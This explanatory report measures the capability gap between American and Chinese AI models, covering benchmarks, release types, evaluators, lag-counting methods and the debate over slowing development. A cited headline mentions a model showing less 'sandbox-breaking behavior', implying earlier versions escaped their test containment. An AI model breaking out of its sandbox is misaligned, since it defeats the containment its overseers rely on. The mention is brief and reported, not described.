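# The gap between countries' leading AI models, the spread of agentic tools and the transparency of frontier developers

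## The frontier, who builds it and how models are released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer physics questions, summarise contracts and read images. Companies in the United States and China build most of the models near the top, and much policy now depends on how far apart the two countries' best models are. The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between two countries' best models at the same date, and the lag is that difference expressed in months. Published estimates of the lag range from almost nothing to eight months or more, partly because analysts measure different things. How widely people use AI tools that act on their behalf, and how little developers disclose about the strongest models, also affect how useful these estimates are.

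Which models count as "frontier" depends on the date. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

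The frontier advanced again in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on the 10th, China's Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on the 16th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which is best depends on the measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting, and that at the next setting down the leaders tie at 62. He also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Fable on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Voters on the Arena website ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the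 last full week of November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The frontier is a small group of models, so anyone comparing countries has to pick one model to represent each. China, too, has more than one candidate. In the same week, Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena's overall leaderboard, while Qwen4-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena's leaderboard for web-page coding.

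### Benchmarks and agentic tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks resemble exams, such as HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 very hard questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. A model's score is the share it gets right. Others set practical work, such as FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, which has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. The grade depends on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt scores zero if it fails a single blocking check, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses both benchmarks. Because tasks and scoring rules differ, percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

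Benchmarks become less useful over time, either because models score so high that the test no longer separates them or because the questions leak into training data. This leak, called contamination, inflates scores without any gain in ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recounts that critics in 2025 said Meta had tuned special variants of its Llama 4 model for a leaderboard and might have trained on test data, which Meta disputed. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, whose questions stay private. Private test sets or withheld answers now account for 60% of Artificial Analysis's index.

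An agentic tool takes a goal, such as "find out why this program crashes", and works toward it in a loop, whereas a plain chatbot replies and stops. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. The loop ends when the model judges the job finished or runs out of budget. The Korea Times defines agentic ability as planning and carrying out complex steps autonomously, with limited human guidance. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code are agentic tools for programmers.

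A harness is the software around a model in a test. It supplies the tools, memory and budget, so the same model can score differently in two harnesses. Harnesses matter more every year because agentic tests are replacing exams. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI reported that the best accuracy on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer chores across several operating systems, had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 gives 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, but that is a different version of the test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

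### Closed-weight, open-weight and fully open release

Training a model means adjusting an enormous list of numbers, called its parameters or "weights", until the model predicts and performs well. The developer ends up with the weights and the code that runs them. Releases differ in how much the developer shares of the weights, the code and the material used to make them.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed-weight model, so its weights stay on the servers that run it. Customers send requests to Anthropic's own platforms or to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Because every request passes through the service, the developer can attach conditions to it, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable has strong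 cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while Mythos has fewer and is offered to organisations that apply for access. If a Fable user asks for something in a blocked category, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The developer of a closed model can also switch it off. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3 for the programmers who build on them.

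Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Moonshot AI first offered it through its own apps and programming interface on 23 October, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the company kept its promise and put the files on Hugging Face, a public repository for models. Anyone can now download the model, run it without asking Moonshot and train it further, and Moonshot cannot recall copies already downloaded.

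Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, but its size and licence still limit its use. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, too much for a single consumer machine, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two licence conditions: a firm that sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.

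The bigger limit is that the weights contain no list of the documents used in training. A researcher who has all 2.8 trillion numbers can test how the model behaves and can sometimes get it to reproduce a passage it has memorised, but cannot look up which books, websites or other models' answers Moonshot used. For example, Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from the training material to make the model less useful to attackers, and that the final version solves 81% of the problems on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. An outsider can use the weights to check how well the published model hacks, but not to check what Moonshot removed.

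A fully open release also includes the training data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, works this way. In November 2025 it published Olmo 3's weights, data and code, along with snapshots of the model taken during training, so that other researchers can trace a behaviour back to its likely source. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and is not a frontier model. Journalists and companies often call both kinds of release "open source", which hides the difference that matters most to anyone trying to audit a model.

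### The developers

The table lists leading developers and a recent top model from each, based on releases described by TecAdmin, TechNode, The Korea Times and Artificial Analysis.

| Developer | Country | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Closed-weight |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | Closed-weight |
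| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Closed-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed-weight |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026; weights in November) | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026 version) | Open-weight |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open-weight |

The strongest American models are mostly closed, and many of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, in which the top closed model on 3 December 2026 was Fable 5.2 and the top open-weight one was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both countries have exceptions. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Raschka's list of open-weight models includes Amazon's Ergo. Comparing open with closed models is therefore not the same as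 comparing China with the United States.

The two countries' industries also differ in how many companies build competitive models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary for Fortune, counts three American companies in serious contention at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese ones producing competitive models. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food-delivery company that released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure, and that watching for one Chinese company to overtake OpenAI may be the wrong test. His point about resilience is reasonable, but most of the published gap figures measure only how good each country's best model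 is, not how many companies produce competitive ones. He also calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai "minor players", which can only refer to their size as companies, because in October those three had the highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index.

France's Mistral AI is the only developer from outside the United States and China in Stanford HAI's chart of leading Arena scores for March 2026, where it ranks below DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model's nationality is a matter of convention. Analysts count Gemini as American because Google owns its developer, Google DeepMind, even though DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

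### Who measures the models

The two most important government bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for capability and security risks. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models against American ones. The Commerce Department also runs the US export controls on AI chips, which is a possible conflict of interest when CAISI evaluates Chinese models. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, concentrates on dangerous capabilities and often tests models before release. Help Net Security reports that it was one of three outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's consent.

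The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the non-profit research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can compare models that were never run on the same tests. The Intelligence Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average. Since October 2026 it has used nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

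Arena, which began as a research project at Berkeley, rates models using people's votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. IT之家 notes that these ratings reflect what users like, which is not the same as what a model can do. Arena's separate leaderboard for agents replaces votes with signs from real working sessions, such as a user confirming that the task is done, a complaint or a failed command.

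Stanford's AI Index, the yearly report from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), mostly compiles other people's measurements. The 2026 edition describes the performance gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed", based on Arena scores from March 2026. Those scores are calculated from users' votes and predate the current flagship models by eight months.

### Why the size of the gap matters to governments

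In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in favour of slowing AI development down. But he wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If the best American models are six months ahead, for example, American developers can delay by up to six months for testing and safeguards without falling behind. If they delay longer, Chinese projects that have not slowed down take the lead. A larger lead allows a longer slowdown, so Amodei wants democracies to keep theirs as large as possible.

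The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed whatever American developers do, but they may not. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that Chinese developers can learn from American systems (training on another model's outputs is known as distillation), and to the extent that they do, a slower frontier would also slow its followers. The budget would then be larger than the lag. Amodei also runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers he wants to hold back, though that does not make his argument wrong.

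Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk by asking how large the budget would have to be. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should first tighten export controls and act against distillation, get further ahead, and then feel comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, she writes, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", a target that nobody would ever have to admit to having reached.

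Her explanation is mostly psychological. People who fear losing a race seize on whatever China seems to have more of, without asking whether it would change the result during a slowdown. Electricity is one of her examples. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but the limited supply of advanced chips and memory holds its developers back, and they cannot turn spare power into computing capacity without that hardware.

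None of this refutes Amodei's arithmetic, which in one respect supports Qian. A three-month lead already allows up to three months of caution, so the arithmetic does not imply a need to "get further ahead first". Both arguments depend on the lead existing. Qian relies on Epoch's index, which she reads as showing China nowhere close to catching up. If Stanford HAI's "effectively closed" were the better description, there would be almost no time for caution.

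## Measuring a capability gap in points, odds and months

Published gap figures come in points, odds or months. Arena and Epoch AI report points on their own scales, and CAISI's points convert directly into the odds that a model solves a task. To convert any of these into months, an analyst has to work out when the leading country's models were at the trailing country's level. Different methods can put the same model one month or four months behind.

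### Arena scores

Stanford's description of the gap as "effectively closed" rests on two Arena scores from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the top American model, had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese one, had 1,464, a lead of 39. Stanford HAI calls the scores "Elo-like", after the rating system for chess players. An Elo rating is a prediction about contests. If d is the difference between two ratings, the chance that the higher-rated side wins is

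P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and P is one half. When d is 400, P is 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are 10 to 1. For a lead of 39 points, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so P is 1/1.80, or about 56%. If people compared the two models' answers to 100 requests and always picked a winner, Claude would get about 56 votes and Dola-Seed about 44.

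In practice, Arena starts with the votes and calculates the ratings that best predict them, so two models' ratings can be compared even if few visitors saw the models side by side. Stanford HAI used the version of the leaderboard with "style control", which adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. The 56% is therefore the expected share when the two answers are similar in style.

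The table applies the formula to four leads that Stanford HAI reports.

| Lead | Points | As a percentage | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 over DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Top US over top Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Top closed over top open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| GPT-4 over Vicuna-13B, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |

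The percentages in the third column carry very little information, because the Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings and the scale has no natural zero. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. Subtracting 1,000 from every score on the leaderboard would leave the two models with 503 and 464 points. They would still be 39 points apart and Claude would still get 56% of the votes, but its lead would become about 8%. Adding 10,000 instead would make it 0.3%. The percentage also depends on which score is the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, which are the results of dividing by the higher and the lower score.

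A 56% share of votes is a real but modest preference. The two models may still differ widely on difficult work, because many requests are easy enough for both to answer well, and votes on those will split roughly evenly however far apart the models are on hard ones.

### CAISI's scores and item response theory

To compare models on difficult work, an evaluator needs tasks with right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) ran such tasks in April 2026 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The calculation behind that figure uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Its formula is

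p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because a single number, the difficulty, describes each task. Fitting it means finding the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of results.

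As with Elo, only differences matter, so adding 5 to every θ and every δ would not change any prediction. CAISI can choose its units, and it converts θ to an Elo-like scale. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. In the DeepSeek evaluation, a 200-point increase multiplies the odds by 3, which is the same rule with √10 rounded to 3.

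CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On an easier one that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%. The same 460 points therefore amount to a difference of 43 percentage points on the middling task, 51 on the hard one and only 9 on the easy one.

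Each score has a margin of 28 points at 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 40 points, and the 93% could be from 92% to 95%. This narrow range covers only the statistical error in fitting this model to these tasks.

The 93% is not a benchmark score. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek solved 46% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79%, well short of 93%. One reason is that an average of 46% can include many tasks that DeepSeek nearly always solves and many that it almost never solves. A stronger model has little to gain on the first group and may still fail much of the second. The one-parameter formula also simplifies by assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

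CAISI gives each of its five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) the same weight, and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. If the calculation used only the nine benchmarks DeepSeek took, the single cybersecurity test would carry a fifth of the total weight and each of the three mathematics contests a fifteenth. The full fit covers 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the actual shares may differ. Without these weights, the largest benchmarks would dominate. SWE-bench Verified, with 489 programming problems, would count about 16 times as much as a mathematics contest with 30.

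Equal weighting is a sensible default, but the measured gap depends on the weights chosen. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek by 71% to 32% on the cybersecurity test, while both scored 96% on one of the mathematics contests, so an evaluator who gave cybersecurity half the weight would probably report a wider gap. The domains can also change between assessments. CAISI's July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning results, so its overall score does not measure quite the same thing as a score from May.

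The margin of error also depends on how many tasks a model has attempted. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on a cybersecurity version of the scale using one benchmark with 41 tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They warned that its margin of error was larger than other models', whose scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

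CAISI can run its own tests on every model it compares. Epoch AI wants to compare models across several years, and no single set of tests suits both the models of 2023 and those of 2026.

Epoch AI's index links tests through the models that have been run on more than one of them. Suppose an old model has been tested only on A, a new model only on B, and a third model on both. If the third model does well on A and badly on B, then B is the harder test, and a good score on B counts for more. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this stitching the benchmarks together. The index now joins 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to *Included benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers collaborated on it. Epoch states that the index is its own independent product.

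Before fitting the index, Epoch adjusts the benchmark scores. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch rescales the results to make guessing worth zero. It also corrects for known errors in the questions. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch keeps the highest. The index therefore measures a model's best performance, regardless of cost.

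Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, its ECI value, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. They correspond to θ and δ in CAISI's formula, except that D measures the difficulty of a whole benchmark rather than a single task. The additional term, α (alpha), is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

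Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The ten-point rise adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, so an ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds, unlike a point on CAISI's scale.

The units are arbitrary here as well. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, so "5% more capable" has no meaning on this scale. The two anchor models have no margin of error because their values are fixed. For the others, Epoch publishes a 90% interval. Its current Bayesian method computes a range of plausible values for each model given all the scores, reports the average, and cuts off the lowest and highest 5% to get the interval.

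Some intervals are wide. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Epoch calculated the intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the results. Intervals of this kind do not account for developers tuning their models to the tests. Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. It may also understate the gap between the countries, since most leading Chinese models have open weights.

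Epoch AI measured the pace of progress by drawing a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering.) The line rises by 14 points a year. A line through ten leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

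### Two ways to count a lag

Most readers want the gap in months, and there are two natural ways to count them.

The *time to match* is how long a leader's record stood before the follower matched it. For a Chinese model, it is the number of months between that model's release and the release of the best American model it equals or beats.

The *head start* is how much earlier the leader first reached the level of the follower's model. It runs from the release of the first American model that was at least as good as the Chinese one to the release of the Chinese model.

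DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, shows how different the answers can be. These are Epoch's figures from September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

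R1 beat o1-preview, which was 130 days old, so the time to match was about four months. R1 also beat o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview and which scores slightly higher, at 136.6. R1 did not beat o1, which was 34 days old, so the head start was about one month.

The two counts differ because the leader advances in jumps. OpenAI went from about 136 to 143 in one release, and R1's score falls between the two. Epoch's trend line smooths out the jumps and passes R1's level in mid-November 2024, which would put R1 about two months behind. All of these estimates are uncertain, because R1's interval overlaps with o1-preview's.

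Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Its stated rule is to take the best Chinese model's score each day and calculate how long it has been since the leading American model was last at or below that score. Read literally, this rule measures the head start. American models were last at or below R1's level the day before o1 came out, so the gap on R1's release day would be about one month, which is less than Epoch's published minimum of four. The four-month minimum fits the time to match, so Epoch most likely counts from the release of the American model that the Chinese one has matched.

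Epoch measures the gap every day, which raises its average because the gap grows as time passes without a match. On the day R1 came out, the gap was about four months. No Chinese model matched o1 over the next four months, so by late May 2025 the gap had grown to more than eight months. DeepSeek then released an updated R1 that scored 142.0, below o1's 142.7. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so the update counts as matching o1 and the gap drops to about five months. Without the one-point tolerance, it would have stayed above eight months.

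CAISI finds the American model with the most similar score and dates the lag from that model's release. That model can be slightly better or slightly worse than the Chinese one, so the result is sometimes a head start and sometimes a time to match. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. For R1, the closest match would be o1, narrowly ahead of o1-mini, which gives a lag of one month. CAISI also fits a trend line to each country's record-setting models, and describes the American frontier as tending to lead by roughly eight months.

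The UK AI Security Institute measures lags the same way as CAISI, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones and tests only cyber skills. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), reports that the institute ran 70 narrow cyber tests and found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6, but it matched the model's overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older than GLM-5.2.

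All of these counts start from a model's release date, but its developer may have had the model for some time before that. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Alibaba's best model of July 2025 scored just below o3, so the American head start was about three months, counting from o3's release. Counting from the announcement, it was about seven months, if the announced version was as capable as the released one.

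### What the scales can support

An Arena gap can help predict which chatbot people will choose. CAISI's scores are better for judging which model can do a difficult job unaided, provided the job resembles CAISI's test tasks. The ECI has the broadest coverage and the longest history, but Epoch warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

CAISI puts GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, and Epoch puts it ahead by 9.4. These points are on different scales, and no fixed rate converts between them because an ECI point corresponds to different odds on different benchmarks. Gaps in months are easier to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI is 149.2, within a point of GPT-5's 150, so Epoch's rule also places DeepSeek's model about eight months behind.

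Months have another advantage. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the logistic curve being the right description of how scores rise with capability. If the true scale were stretched at the top, a gap of nine points would mean something different at 150 than at 130. The time to match and the head start would stay the same, because they depend only on which model is better and when each came out. (Epoch's one-point tolerance is a small exception, and trend lines a larger one.)

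The drawback of measuring the gap in months is that the result also depends on the speed of progress. The lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the number of points the leader gains per year. If the best Chinese model is 7 ECI points behind, the lag is 14 months at 6 points a year, the rate at which American developers improved non-reasoning models, but only six months at 14 points a year. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag even when the gap in points stays the same. If the lag stays at seven months while progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the gap grows from 3.5 points to about 8.

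The lag is the time the leader took to get from the follower's level to its own. The follower may need more or less time to make the same gain, and Amodei's argument depends on how long the follower would need. If American developers stopped completely with a lead of 7 points, a Chinese developer gaining 14 points a year would catch up in six months. If the pause also slowed the Chinese developer to 7 points a year, catching up would take a year.

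## How the gaps between countries have moved since 2023

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

In May 2023 the best American model on Arena was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the best Chinese one was ChatGLM-6B, a small model from Tsinghua University and the start-up that later renamed itself Z.ai. Stanford HAI charts a wide gap between them but doesn't give ChatGLM-6B's score. Its other figures show that the best open-weight model that month, Vicuna-13B, was 174 points behind GPT-4. ChatGLM-6B also had open weights, so it was at least that far behind.

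GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lag in Epoch's US–China series averaged seven months and peaked at 14. The peak must have come before DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, because the lag stayed well below 14 months afterwards, and it probably came while GPT-4 led.

Chinese developers gained quickly during 2024. In Stanford HAI's Arena series, the top Chinese model was first ChatGLM-6B, then one of Alibaba's Qwen models, then GLM-4 and then DeepSeek-R1. By February 2025, R1 trailed o1 by only 5 points, with 1,400 to o1's 1,405.

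That figure is uncertain. The previous year's edition of the AI Index put the American lead in the same month at 23 points (1,385 against 1,362), according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* (2025). The two editions probably disagree because they used different versions of the leaderboard. Stanford HAI took the newer figures from a March 2026 export with style control switched on, and Arena recalculates its ratings as votes come in. The difference is small in practice, because even with a 23-point lead a model would win only about 53% of the votes.

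Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. This is doubtful for Arena. State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the industry, tracks whether China has taken the lead, and as of July 2026 its page listed no Chinese model that had taken and held first place on Arena's overall leaderboard. R1 may have been ahead for a few days, which would fit both accounts. Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI.

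### Where "17.5 to 31.6 percentage points" comes from

When the 2026 edition of the AI Index appeared in April, press reports compared its 2.7% gap with a much larger earlier one. For example, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

Those numbers come from the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), and describe the end of 2023. The report compared the two countries' leading models on four benchmarks. The American lead was 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), 13.5 on MMMU (university-level questions with images), 24.3 on MATH (competition problems) and 31.6 on HumanEval (short programming exercises). The range reported in the press leaves out the smallest lead, on MMMU. The newer edition's Arena chart begins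 in May 2023, so the writer probably attached that chart's start date to the previous edition's numbers.

The bigger problem is that the figures are in different units. A gap of 17.5 percentage points on MMLU is a difference in the share of questions answered correctly. If the American model got 80 questions out of 100 right, the Chinese one got 62 or 63. The 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, on a scale with no natural zero. The two measures can't be converted into each other, so "down from 31.6 to 2.7" does not measure any change in the gap.

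Changes in the gap can be measured within each series. At the end of 2024, the gaps on the four benchmarks were 0.3 points on MMLU, 8.1 on MMMU, 1.6 on MATH and 3.7 on HumanEval, so most of the catching up on those tests took place within a single year. On Arena, the American lead fell from at least 174 points in May 2023 to 5 in February 2025, then rose to 39 in March 2026. It was at its narrowest more than a year before Stanford HAI described the gap as "effectively closed". The lead was still modest in March 2026, but it had grown since February 2025, while the press comparison suggests that it had shrunk.

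The near-parity on MMLU at the end of 2024 may understate the gap, because strong models were already scoring close to the top of such tests. CAISI's later results show that two models can score almost the same on a harder version, MMLU-Pro, and still differ widely at fixing real software. R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-5, which came out seven months later, scored 89.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, R1 scored 25.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.0%.

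### The second half of 2025

On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model, which scores 145.3 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table from early 2026. The best American model at the time, xAI's Grok 4, scores 147.4. The gap of about two points is well within the margins of error, so China and the United States were about as close on the ECI in late July 2025 as they had been on Arena in February.

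The gap then grew from two points to almost nine by mid-November, as the top American score rose and the top Chinese score did not. GPT-5 came out in August with a score of 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed in November with 154.0. Three other Chinese flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out between September and December and score between 144.6 and 145.3. At the end of December China was eight and a half months behind, more than the seven-month average, because American models had passed the level of Qwen3-Max in April.

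Kimi K2 Thinking is the best-documented of these models because CAISI evaluated it in the month it came out. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The gap varied by subject. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 56.2% of the tasks, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was then more than five months old. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 83.8% to GPT-5's 86.9%. In mathematics, it led 93.1% to 91.8% on one contest and trailed 84.3% to 91.9% on another.

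CAISI described the model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, released in August. That fits the software result, a gain of 1.4 percentage points, but the model gained about seven points on both mathematics contests. Progress over the whole of 2025 was much larger, with the best Chinese result on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests rising from R1's 25.4% in January to 56.2% in November.

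CAISI's evaluation also found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers aligned with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in its question set when the model was tested in Chinese, against 7% in English. The model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in the same period after its release. CAISI still took the release as a sign of growing depth, because more Chinese companies were now producing models at the domestic frontier. Arena's March 2026 ranking supports that reading, since the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, came from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had not held that place before in Stanford HAI's series.

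Other observers rated the same model, Kimi K2 Thinking, much more highly. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally* (2025) reported on 8 November that Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind only GPT-5, with 67 points on its index. Gemini 3 Pro came out ten days later.

### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

In spring 2026, the gap between the US and China on Artificial Analysis's index was 6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, each scored 54, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

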